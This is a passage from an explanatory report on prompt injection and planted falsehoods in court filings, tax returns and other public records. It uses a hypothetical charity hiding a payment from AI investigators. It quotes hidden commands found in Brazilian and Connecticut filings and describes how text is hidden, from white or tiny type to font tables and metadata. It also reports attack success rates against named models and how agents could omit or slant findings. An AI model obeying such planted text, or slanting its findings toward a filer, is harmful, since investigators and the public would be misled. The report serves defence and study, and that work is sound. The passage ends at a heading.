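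The attack is harder for a filer than for Chang and colleagues, who built each string for a question they already knew. A filer has to guess the question. Small differences in wording matter little. In a test with email, AI agents often rephrased the user's question before searching, and the planted email still reached the top five almost every time. A filer who guesses an entirely different question might have more trouble. The filer also has to guess the embedding model. Strings built for one small open model reached the top five only 10 percent of the time with OpenAI's model, although strings built for OpenAI's model averaged 74 percent across the models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test searches that combine keywords with similarity, or systems that re-rank the results with a second model. Both are common, and either might stop the attack.

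However, the finding that plain planted text was never retrieved probably overstates the difficulty for a filer, because the test instruction had nothing to do with the questions. Marrow Bay's lines mention the fund, its spending and its suppliers, which an investigator would ask about, so they might rank well without any special string. A planted falsehood is even easier to retrieve. The form's false "no" about business with relatives answers the investigator's question directly, so a good search should find it.

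### When the investigator loads the whole file

An investigator interested in one organisation may not need to search. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, a single request to Claude can include up to 600 PDF pages, or 100 for models with a smaller context window. If each of Marrow Bay's returns ran to 40 pages, ten years of them would total 400 pages, and the investigator could load them all in one request under the 600-page limit.

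This means the planted text no longer has to outscore other passages to be retrieved, so the fund doesn't need to guess the question or the embedding model. It only has to put the text somewhere in its own filings. The text will then be in the context window every time, though the model may still give it little weight.

The investigator still has good reason to load everything, because a search can miss the one page that mentions the caterer, and a careful human auditor would read the whole file. A compromise such as running many searches within one charity's filings restores little of the barrier, because the agent will end up reading most of the passages.

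Page images may also offer less protection in long files. A decade of tax returns can easily exceed 120 pages, the length at which Gemini's web chat let hidden text through. Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude* says that files in a Claude project, a shared folder available to the model across conversations, are mostly reduced to their extracted text. If an investigator collects an organisation's records in such a folder, the model may lose the page images but will still read the filer's text.

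### What splitting and copying remove

Converting a PDF to plain text discards the evidence that someone hid part of it. According to *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026), the conversion can remove the text's position, its font, any notes attached to it, and the setting that made it invisible. A sentence in white one-point type then looks the same as a sentence in the body of a contract. Screening tools that look for hidden text therefore work best on the original file.

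Splitting the text into passages removes more information about its source. If the software cuts a Form 990 just below the Schedule O heading, the model may receive a paragraph calling the fund's spending ordinary, with nothing to show that the fund wrote it. But Liu and Ming note that splitting may also break up a planted passage, and half an instruction may have no effect.

Copying spreads the stripped version to people who never had the original. According to Clearinghouse's *Text URL*, the documentation for a litigation archive's data service, a request for a document's text returns only an ID number and the text. The archive makes its text by OCR or by hand, so most hidden text should be lost before anyone downloads it. An archive that copies the text layer would pass the hidden text on, and a user could not tell which method an archive had used unless the archive recorded it.

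CourtListener records whether each document's text came from OCR and, if it has the PDF, where to find it. An agent could use this to compare a suspicious passage with the page it came from, but only if the people who built the agent's index kept those details with every passage.

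## Planted instructions found in court filings and other documents

Courts in Brazil and the United States have caught lawyers and litigants hiding instructions to AI systems in their filings. Nearly all the known cases date from 2026, and most are Brazilian. The filers wanted to win their lawsuits, so they aimed the instructions at AI tools that judges or opposing lawyers might use.

### The Parauapebas case

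Two lawyers hid an instruction to AI systems in a petition to a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Amazonian state of Pará, by writing it in white letters on a white background. They instructed any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever command it received. Their client was claiming R$842,500 (about $165,000) from an employer who he said had kept him off the books for three years. The court decided the case on 12 May 2026. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso state bar, quotes the original Portuguese in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*.

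The court used Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps judges in Brazil's labour courts. The regional court that developed Galileu said in a statement, reproduced in translation in AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), that the tool flagged the hidden passage, showed the user a prominent alert and kept the passage out of the text it processed. The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior, then examined the passage himself. Lerer, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, adds that a clerk exposed the words by changing the font colour, while Sagin credits the court's analysis of the file. These accounts are consistent if the software flagged the passage and people then confirmed it, but the fullest description of Galileu's role comes from the court that developed it.

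The planted sentence makes most sense as a message to whatever AI tool the employer's lawyer might use to draft the defence. In Brazilian procedure, the defendant contests a petition by filing an answer, and challenging the claimant's documents is also the defendant's job. A judge's tool would have no answer to file. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, gives the same reading, though Lerer and others describe the case as an attack on the court's AI. The machine translation in Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* uses "respond to" instead of "contest", which hides this clue from English readers.

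In Zeller's translation, the judge found that the lawyers meant to make "any AI system used by the opposing party or by the court itself" produce a superficial response or a biased draft judgment, so he did not have to decide which system was the target. Based on the wording of the planted instruction alone, the opposing lawyer's tool was the more likely target, but the court's tool happened to read the petition first.

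The lawyers' explanation partly supports this. According to eDiscovery Today's *Lawyers Put Prompt Injection* (2026), they denied trying to influence the court or any official, and called the command a legitimate attempt to protect their client, the worker, from the AI. It is hard to see what protection he needed, because a tool that drafted a thorough defence for the employer would have been doing ordinary legal work. The command could help the worker only by making that defence worse.

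The command had no effect. The employer never answered the claim or came to the hearing, so there was no defence to weaken, and Galileu had blocked the passage. The judge upheld part of the worker's claim.

The judge fined the two lawyers 10 percent of the claim's value, about R$84,250 ($16,500), and reported them to the state bar and the regional court's disciplinary office. Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure allows a fine of up to 20 percent for an act against the dignity of justice. Sagin says the judge chose half the maximum because the conduct was grave and the fine had to deter others, but the command had done no concrete harm.

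It was less obvious that a judge could fine lawyers, because the same article of the code normally leaves their discipline to the bar to protect their independence. Santos Junior reasoned that only a lawyer drafts a petition, that the worker had neither the technical knowledge nor the access to add such a command, and that a lawyer who sabotages the courts loses the protection. He also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, so nobody had to prove that an AI system had followed the command, which would often be impossible without the system's logs. The lawyers could appeal.

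### Other cases in Brazil's lower courts

Brazilian lawyers have good reason to expect that AI tools will read their filings. Sagin lists such tools at both of the country's highest courts, in the labour courts and in many state courts. Mato Grosso's tool, LexIA, loads case files automatically and can switch between commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. National rules require judges to review the tools' output. Sagin warns other lawyers not to assume that court software filters out hidden text, because most courts rely mainly on that human review.

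More cases came to light within weeks. A proposal by the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB (2026) cites a São Paulo civil court that ordered a lawyer to explain hidden instructions in a petition. Ferraz (2026), in *Prompt injection no TJMG*, describes two cases that judges in the state of Minas Gerais found in May. In Ibirité, a lawyer had put instructions in the footers of an appeal, telling AI tools to favour his client whenever they summarised it. In Belo Horizonte, another lawyer had told the court's tool to grant his requests without careful analysis. The judges fined both lawyers and referred them to the bar and the police.

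The Belo Horizonte command would have little effect on any tool other than a judge's, but the Ibirité footers could affect many more readers, because a reporter or researcher would also ask an agent for a summary first.

A judge in Sousa, Paraíba, fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 for using hidden AI commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado por uso de comandos ocultos de IA em petição* (2026). PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge refused the lawyer's request to suspend the sanction. In Bahia, a labour court fined a lawyer after Galileu flagged another hidden command, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

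The bar in Rondônia went further and suspended a lawyer from practice while it investigated hidden commands in a petition. A suspension could cost a working lawyer far more than the fines. Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reports that the bar's leadership acted on its own initiative, before the court's formal notice arrived, and that the bar's council still had to confirm the suspension.

### Brazil's two highest courts

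The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which has the last word on most questions of federal law, began looking for such text systematically. On 3 June, the court's AI office presented a preliminary analysis of how to detect planted instructions, according to the minutes in STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026). Two days later, Ferraz reported that the court had identified at least 11 affected cases from four states. Bonin's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (2026) reports that the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by 11 November.

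The first number is a count of cases and the second is a count of filings, and one case can contain many filings, so the two numbers do not show that the practice nearly quadrupled. The court was also developing its detection methods between the two counts, so it may have found older text that it had missed. Forty is a minimum for one court, and it does not measure how many of the commands worked.

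The Supreme Federal Court, which rules on constitutional questions, dealt with its first such case in September. It involved a public servant who had gained a post through a racial quota and lost it when a Minas Gerais court found an error in the order of appointments. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, reports that her lawyer had hidden the same passage of more than 400 words twice in one document. Under a heading about strong arguments for granting the appeal, the passage set out her side of the case and suggested an outcome.

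The court's technology office alerted the justice in charge, Cristiano Zanin, who said he does not use AI to analyse cases. The lawyer admitted what he had done and said his client had not known. He said he had acted out of distress that the lower courts had not considered his argument. When online voting opened on 25 September, Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine the lawyer two months' minimum wage (R$3,242, or roughly $600). Zanin also had the matter reported to the bar and federal prosecutors.

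The invisible passage contained arguments instead of the usual command to a machine. If the lawyer had printed them in black, they would have been a normal part of his appeal that Zanin could have read and the other side could have answered. A filter that looks only for orders addressed to an AI system might have missed them, but a check for invisible text would catch them regardless of their content.

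On 1 October Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000, according to *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026). The lawyer's client was accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on government buildings in Brasília. *Moraes multa advogado por incluir comando oculto em petição para burlar IA* (Ferreira Júnior, 2026) reports that the court's system had found a hidden instruction in the petition to deny all of GPT's commands. Moraes held that this went beyond the regular use of AI tools, according to Terra's *Moraes multa advogado de réu do 8/01 por "prompt oculto"* (2026). It is unclear what the lawyer expected to gain. Taken literally, the instruction might stop a tool from working on the petition, but it contains no request to favour anyone.

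RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) reported a fine on 3 November for an instruction in small letters with the same wording. This is probably the October case rather than a third one.

The Parauapebas fine was 26 times the fine Zanin and Moraes voted for, mainly because the Parauapebas judge based it on a share of the claim's value and the justices based theirs on the minimum wage. A $600 fine would hardly deter an organisation trying to hide a $400,000 payment. Referral to the bar is a serious threat to a lawyer, but it would not deter a charity's director who wrote the hidden text himself. According to Macia, Brazil's National Council of Justice had issued recommendations against hidden commands before the justices began voting.

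### *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*

Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. of the Connecticut Superior Court imposed the first known American sanction on 6 August 2026. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations, discrimination and other matters. The clerk had already denied one of his motions. In late July he filed a motion for default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant has failed to respond properly.

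Elliott hid instructions throughout the filing in white three-point type, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. They told any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with the filing. They also called for the clerk's denial to be reversed, according to the wording that the law firm Alston & Bird reproduces from the decision. The quoted text is garbled, with one sentence breaking into another, as if pasted together from two drafts.

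Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, report that Spader noticed unusual white space while reviewing the docket on paper. The court compared the motion with Elliott's other pleadings, looked more closely and found the hidden words without the help of software. After Spader warned him to stop, Elliott hid more text in later filings, this time jokes and a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip.

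The instruction could not have influenced the court, because the Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings. A litigant may have no way of knowing whether a court uses AI this way. The law firm Holland & Hart notes that American courts take different approaches to AI-assisted review and do not always disclose them.

Elliott called the filing an "audit" of the court. He told 404 Media that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the text, or an AI system would come across it and so confirm that it had processed the document. In fact, a person found the text without any AI, an outcome he had ruled out. Checking for AI use might justify a harmless marker, such as a request to name a particular fruit, but it does not explain why the text asked for agreement with his motion. If the audit had worked as he described, he might have learned the result from a ruling that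 his own instruction had distorted.

Spader did not accept the explanation and objected mainly to the secrecy. He wrote that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". He compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side talks to the judge without the other side's knowledge. The defendant's lawyers could not see the argument, so they could not answer it. Like Santos Junior, he held that a failed attempt was still improper.

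No American precedent closely fitted the case, so Spader relied on Connecticut's rules and the court's inherent authority. Those rules treat a signature on a filing as certifying that it is made in good faith, and he found that hidden instructions are incompatible with good faith. He cited the Parauapebas ruling only as an illustration. He also distinguished a June decision in which Connecticut's Supreme Court had sanctioned a lawyer over citations invented by an AI tool, because that lawyer had been negligent, while Elliott had acted on purpose.

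The lawsuit continues, but Elliott has lost the right to file electronically and must bring printed copies to the court. Alston & Bird call this a narrow sanction that keeps the courts open to him and prevents further attempts, because planted instructions are "an inherently digital tactic". Elliott objected that clerks scan paper filings, so light grey text could still get through. He has a point, because faint grey letters can survive printing and scanning, and OCR may then pick them up. White letters would disappear on white paper. An instruction in plain black type would survive, but the judge could also read it.

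404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When 404 Media asked whether the filing contained a planted instruction, ChatGPT answered that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This is mildly reassuring, but it is one trial on one product. The motion may have been weak enough to lose even without the hidden text, and 404 Media describes no comparison with a clean copy. A model's account of what influenced its answer is also poor evidence of what actually did. In addition, ChatGPT mentioned the text in reply to a direct question, which a user who suspected nothing would not have asked.

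404 Media had downloaded the filings from the Connecticut courts' website with the hidden words still in them. An investigative agent gathering lawsuits against the New York Bariatric Group could have collected the same files. Elliott was thinking of the court, but he addressed his text to any AI model that reviewed the document. The instruction would have pushed the investigative agent to overstate the case against the company. An investigator who distrusts only documents from the institution under investigation would not be looking for instructions planted by its accuser.

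Neither ruling settles what would happen to a party that hid text meant only for reporters. Spader's reasoning would probably still apply, because the filing would contain a message that the judge and the opponent could not see. But the Parauapebas judge described the offence as an attempt to manipulate justice, so a lawyer could argue that it does not cover misleading a newspaper.

### Research papers and job applications

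Hidden instructions were found in research papers before courts found them in filings. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to give favourable reviews. Their authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who leave the work to AI. This resembles Elliott's defence and has the same flaw, since hidden text can catch AI use without requesting a favourable result.

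Job applicants have planted hidden text on a larger scale. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, cite a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés that found hidden text aimed at screening software in about 1 percent of them. More than 90 percent of the hidden passages listed invented skills, jobs and qualifications rather than giving instructions.

Applicants and charities have different things to hide, so the 1 percent figure is weak evidence about tax returns. The kind of text the applicants hid is more useful. Most of them hid a planted falsehood rather than an instruction to an AI system, perhaps because they expected software to look for particular skills and credentials. If filers did the same, an investigator who searched records for phrases addressed to an AI system would miss most of the hidden text.

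### Tax returns, public comments and government datasets

No well-known case involves an instruction planted in a tax return, a government dataset or a comment on a draft rule. None of the planted instructions in the court cases targeted an agent that was auditing an institution. The closest parallel in a public register is the pair of British company names written as computer code.

Bush and Gray consider patent applications vulnerable to planted instructions too. The US patent office charges extra for applications that are not in DOCX, a word-processor format, and its examiners use AI to search for similar inventions. Outsiders can add documents to someone else's application, so a competitor could plant text in a file that carries the applicant's name. An applicant who hid text to steer an examiner's tools could end up with an unenforceable patent. Bush and Gray give no example of anyone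 planting text in a patent application.

Planted instructions may really be rarer outside the courts. A litigant knows roughly when the judge and the opposing lawyer will read a petition and what they will have to decide, while a charity can only guess whether, when and why an agent will read its tax return. Many charities also have nothing to hide.

They may also have gone unnoticed. Usually no opposing lawyer examines a tax return or a comment, and the IRS's format checks and the agencies' screening rules aren't designed to catch text written for AI systems.

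A researcher could learn more with little effort by downloading the bulk files of charity returns and comments and searching the free text for phrases addressed to an AI system. This would catch Marrow Bay's lines on Schedule O but miss any instruction that doesn't mention AI, and comment attachments would need a separate check for hidden letters. Finding nothing would still be worth reporting, since it would at least show that open attempts are rare.

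### Why the known attempts are so crude

Most of the people in these cases planted their instructions clumsily. They used white or tiny text, often addressed the machine openly, and in several cases asked for the whole result at once. These cases may not be typical, because the courts' detection methods work best on clumsy attempts.

Galileu flagged text that a person could not see, and Spader noticed a gap on a printed page. Neither sign would appear if the instruction were in ordinary type on page 28 of an exhibit. Changing the font colour would not expose an altered font lookup table. Lerer identifies document metadata and invisible characters as other ways to hide instructions, and warns that no court in Argentina has a procedure for detecting them. More speculatively, he suggests that someone could influence a model through patterns of spacing or the order of certain terms.

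A made-up example shows how much uneven detection can distort the picture. Suppose lawyers file 100 crude instructions and 100 subtle ones, and courts find half of the crude ones but only 2 percent of the subtle ones. The public would hear of 50 crude cases and two subtle ones, so about 96 percent of the known attempts would be crude, although the true share was half. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so nobody can correct the known cases for this effect.

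Failed instructions are also easier to notice than successful ones. If a model refuses an instruction and reports it, the user learns that the text is there, but if it obeys, the user gets a fluent summary with something missing and has no particular reason to inspect the file. The known cases therefore cannot show how often planted instructions work. In Connecticut the court was not using AI to read filings, in Parauapebas the tool blocked the text, and Zanin said he did not use AI to analyse cases.

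Some cases are also more likely to become public than others. Judges announce their sanctions, but a law firm that finds hidden text in an opponent's documents may prefer to use it in settlement talks. A company that finds it in a supplier's proposal may just choose another supplier. Reporters may not consider a planted instruction newsworthy if their agent ignored it.

Forty filings in one Brazilian court and one sanction in the United States are weak evidence that Brazilian lawyers plant instructions more often, because differences between countries partly reflect how hard each one has looked. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice was working on detection by June, while the Connecticut case was discovered because of a blank patch on paper.

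Sagin expects later audits to find hidden text easily, because a national repository called Codex stores court documents as plain text. By 2023 it held about 3.6 billion documents from 144 million cases. Auditors could search these for sentences addressed to an AI, but plain text does not record whether the letters were white, so they would need the original files to prove that anyone had hidden the sentences.

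## How often planted instructions change a model's output

Planted instructions usually fail against the best current models. They work more often against smaller models and against any agent that an attacker can target repeatedly. The best figures come from a study of ordinary web pages and from staged attacks on AI agents, because the court cases cannot show how often planted instructions work.

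### Planted instructions on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, for instructions aimed at AI systems. Two services that scan internet servers supplied about 3,300 more leads. The team searched for 3,963 typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, then checked the 31,206 matches to remove tutorials and articles about prompt injection. That left 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages.

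In the Common Crawl sample, about eight pages in every million contained a planted instruction. The true number is higher, because the team could find only known wordings, nearly all in English. They would probably have missed the Brazilian petitions, as well as Marrow Bay's lines, which don't tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code. White text, tiny letters and similar tricks brought the share that visitors couldn't see to 87 percent. About half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before a page. A charity can't write the headers of a tax office's website, so it couldn't use this method, which was the most common. It is more like someone who posts a job advertisement on another company's site. Such contributed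 content held 18 percent of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample, and user comments held another 2 percent.

More than half of the instructions were meant to make the software produce rubbish, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Many others were meant to stop AI companies from reusing personal information or copyrighted text. Only about a tenth were meant to improve how an AI system describes a person, product or source, which is the aim closest to Marrow Bay's.

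### What 13 models did with them

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different instructions, picked at random, by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, making 5,200 trials, and the researchers read every answer. They counted an instruction as effective if the model followed it instead of writing the summary.

| Format of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to give a usable answer |
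|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, following 8 percent of the instructions in plain text. The other groups of models followed between 2.4 and 3.4 percent.

Plain text probably did worst because, as with PDFs, the conversion removes the signs that a sentence was hidden. Some of the rates are low because long pages overflowed some models' context windows, leaving no usable answer. If only usable answers count, the rate for HTML rises from 1.1 to about 1.4 percent. The true difference from plain text may be smaller still, since the small models failed most often and were also the most likely to follow planted instructions. But the snapshots caused few failures and had the same low rate as HTML, so page structure probably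 does help.

The first row applies to an agent that reads text extracted from PDFs. Electronic tax returns keep their field labels, which at least identify a passage as coming from Schedule O.

Closed commercial models pointed out a planted instruction in 25 percent of trials, and small models did so in 5 percent. In six trials, a model identified the instruction and obeyed it anyway, so a warning in the output doesn't prove that the rest of the answer is sound.

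These trials are weak evidence about audits. Most of the instructions told the model to abandon its task, and an investigator who asked about a charity's spending and got a story about a unicorn would notice immediately. Marrow Bay wants a normal summary that leaves out the caterer. Models might resist that less, because developers train them to distrust commands to ignore earlier instructions, while a request to treat some spending as ordinary resembles an explanation an honest filer might give. But the models in these trials saw one page and answered once, whereas an investigative agent can run more searches and may find the payment elsewhere.

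### Success rates for the newest models

AI developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. Many of the results on planted instructions come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions with prizes for attacking AI agents.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation so far, knew which action they had to trigger, and could revise their text after each failure. A filer has none of these advantages, and the paper treats its rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

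Gray Swan has since built a fixed test from attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September, report results on this test. Anthropic also reports tests with more persistent attackers. The table's figures don't include the effect of the extra software that Anthropic uses to detect planted instructions.

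| Test | Model | Success per attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | GPT-6 Astra | — | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | — | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
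| Web browsing, with attacks written for an older model | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.6% | 10 of 110 scenarios within 10 attempts |
| Operating a computer screen, with an attacker trained on the test | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Writing code, with a stronger attacker trained on the test | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |

The two companies used slightly different sets of fixed attacks, so small differences between their models mean little. In Anthropic's comparison, attacks on most models from other developers succeeded within 15 attempts between 24 and 53 percent of the time. The comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days later.

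An investigator can learn little about Fable 5.1 from the 56.9 percent for coding. Gray Swan had trained the attacking program on the same 40 scenarios, and every successful attack hit an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's software passes requests that look like hacking. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests in this test, and none of those attacks succeeded. Questions about a charity's catering bills should rarely cause such a handover, but the model that answers may not be the one the investigator chose.

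A model's score also depends on how recent the attacks are. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8 percent, on a set with newer attacks and scenarios. Gray Swan held further competitions in July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the next set may be harder again. The models change too, and Anthropic released a successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

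The success rate was lower in OpenAI's internal test, where GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of planted instructions, so about one in 480 succeeded. Its predecessor resisted 96.23 percent. But OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models, so Astra may resist them better than it would resist attacks from other sources. Gray Swan's test is therefore better evidence.

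A newsroom that runs a cheaper model on its own computers, perhaps to keep its documents private, should expect planted instructions to succeed more often. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked four Chinese models from 2026 whose weights anyone can download. On one standard test, fixed instructions worked in 12 to 33 percent of cases, depending on the model. When a program revised the instructions after each failure, the rates rose to between 18 and 48 percent. On a second test, they rose from under 4 percent to between 33 and 90 percent. The leading commercial models are harder to attack in this way. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) says that earlier attacking programs that learned by trial and error found no successful attack on them, with the reported exception of GPT-Red.

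Most filers can't revise their text like this. A charity, for example, files once a year and never sees the agent's answer. But a filer could test the text privately on a commercial model before filing. The low rates for a single attempt therefore apply better to filers who don't test their text than to those who do, although even those who do have to guess which model will read the filing and what question it will be asked.

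### Hijacked actions and slanted findings

Almost all the staged attacks above were meant to make the agent do something its user did not authorise, such as deleting files, sending private data to a stranger or making a payment. Marrow Bay instead wants the agent to carry out only the investigator's task, but to slant the findings by leaving out the payment to the caterer or describing it as routine.

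Researchers measure hijacked actions partly because software can check for them. For example, if an agent sends money to the attacker's account, the transfer appears in the log. In 39 of the 41 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. In most of them, a model also checked whether the agent's answer concealed what had happened.

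One of their scenarios comes close to a slanted finding. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted instruction in a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would then miss the deadline. But the forbidden action was marking the message as read, so an agent that only left it out of the summary would not have met that part of the test.

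An omission is harder to score because every summary leaves things out. An agent might skip the caterer because of the planted lines, or because it judged other items more important. Telling these apart would require running the same question many times on the return with the lines and on a clean copy, then comparing how often the payment appears. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a small effect, such as a fall from 90 to 85 percent, takes nearly 700 runs of each version, so 404 Media's single trial with ChatGPT is weak evidence.

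None of the benchmarks described here measures how often planted text makes an agent omit or soften a finding about an institution. The closest study is the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a seller's instructions greatly increased approval of its product. Its design is close to what an audit test would need, because the researchers ran each case with neutral text from the seller and again with planted instructions, keeping the facts about the assistant's three options the same.

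The instructions told the assistant to keep the seller's product in focus, link it to the user's needs and offer help with it. They didn't call for lying or exceeding its permissions. In a third of the cases, the product was the weaker choice on quality and cost, but approval still rose for all six simulated users in all three test environments. A user who checked the assistant's statements against the product records could have found all of them accurate.

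The study shows that planted text can slant an assistant's advice without hijacking its actions. But the seller wanted attention for its product, while Marrow Bay wants to hide a payment. The assistant's job was also to make recommendations, which gave the seller a preference to influence. If an investigator asks directly whether the fund paid any relatives of its officers, the agent has less room to omit the payment than if the investigator asks for an overview of the fund's spending.

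Even so, slanting probably works more often than hijacking on the same model. An instruction to send an email is suspicious in a tax return, but a charity's explanation of its spending may be legitimate. Safeguards that block dangerous actions also wouldn't stop slanting, because it doesn't require any. Many investigative agents can only search and read, so a slanted finding is the main harm that a planted instruction could do through them.

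Chu found no benchmark that tests for influence building up over several sessions, which leaves another gap in the evidence on long investigations. If the planted lines in the return lead an agent to save a note that Marrow Bay's spending is ordinary, that note could affect the agent's work a month later, even if it doesn't reopen the return.

### From one document to a hundred

A low success rate can still add up over many documents. If a planted instruction works with probability p each time, and n attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success is:

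1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1 percent on the fixed attacks, that chance is about 10 percent.

In tests of two Claude models, repeated attacks succeeded less often than they would have if the attempts were independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on a single attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded 38 percent of the time within ten and 99 percent within 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a screen-operating agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the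 time on a single attempt and 78.6 percent within 200. At that single-attempt rate, 30 independent attempts would almost guarantee a success.

The difference is even larger in Anthropic's screen-operating test of Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. The attacker succeeded in 2.5 percent of attempts. If the 200 attempts per scenario were independent, it should have succeeded at least once in nearly all 14 scenarios, but it did so in six.

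The likely explanation is that some situations are vulnerable and others hardly at all. Suppose an instruction works 10 percent of the time in ten investigations and never works in 90 others, so its average success rate is 1 percent. After 100 attempts on each investigation, it will almost certainly have worked at least once in all ten vulnerable ones and in none of the rest, which is 10 percent of the total. If the instruction had a 1 percent chance of working on every attempt in every investigation, that share would be about 63 percent.

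Attempts in public records are likely to be even less independent. If Marrow Bay copies the same lines into ten annual returns, an agent that ignores them in the first return will probably ignore them in the others.

This dependence can also help the filer. Suppose three of the fund's filings mention the caterer, and each contains planted lines that have a 1 percent chance of hiding the payment. If the three results were independent, the payment would disappear from all three once in a million investigations. If the same wording always works or fails on all three together, it would disappear once in a hundred. The second figure is probably closer, so an investigator gains little from using the same model to compare several documents by the same filer.

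A planted instruction can work and still not change the agent's finding. If an agent adds up 100 invoices of equal size and a planted line makes it skip one, the total falls by 1 percent. But if only one document names the caterer, skipping it could end the inquiry. Marrow Bay knows which document that is and can plant its instructions there. The damage also depends on how the agent reads. If it summarises each document separately, an instruction mostly affects how the model treats the document containing it. If it loads all the documents together, one instruction can affect how the model treats the rest.

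The chance of at least one success matters most to a data thief, who may need only one agent to obey. Someone hiding a payment needs to fool every investigator, because any one who finds it can publish it. If five investigators worked independently, an instruction that succeeded 90 percent of the time against each would hide the payment from all five only 59 percent of the time. The odds of hiding it are better if all five use the same model, and better still if only one investigator ever looks.

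## False statements in tax, company and securities filings

A planted falsehood works even when the model does its job properly, so it doesn't have to overcome the training that teaches models to distrust planted instructions. Suppose an investigator asks whether the Marrow Bay Relief Fund does business with its director's relatives, and the fund has falsely answered "no" on its Form 990. The agent retrieves the form, reads the answer correctly, cites the right page and falsely reports that there is no such business.

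A careful agent would accurately write that the fund "declared" no business with relatives. But the agent can easily drop the word "declared" when it condenses a hundred findings into a page, or a reporter can drop it when condensing that page into a sentence.

A filter for planted instructions would find none in Marrow Bay's "no," and if it blocked that answer, it would also block the same answer from thousands of honest charities.

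The false answer can also end the inquiry early. Agents that plan their own searches use the first documents they find to decide what to look for next. According to *FORGE* (2026), which describes attacks on such agents, one false document read early can steer the research plan and pull more false evidence into later rounds. Marrow Bay wouldn't need to plant anything more, because an agent that accepts the "no" has little reason to look up who owns the catering firm.

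### The fake bid for Avon

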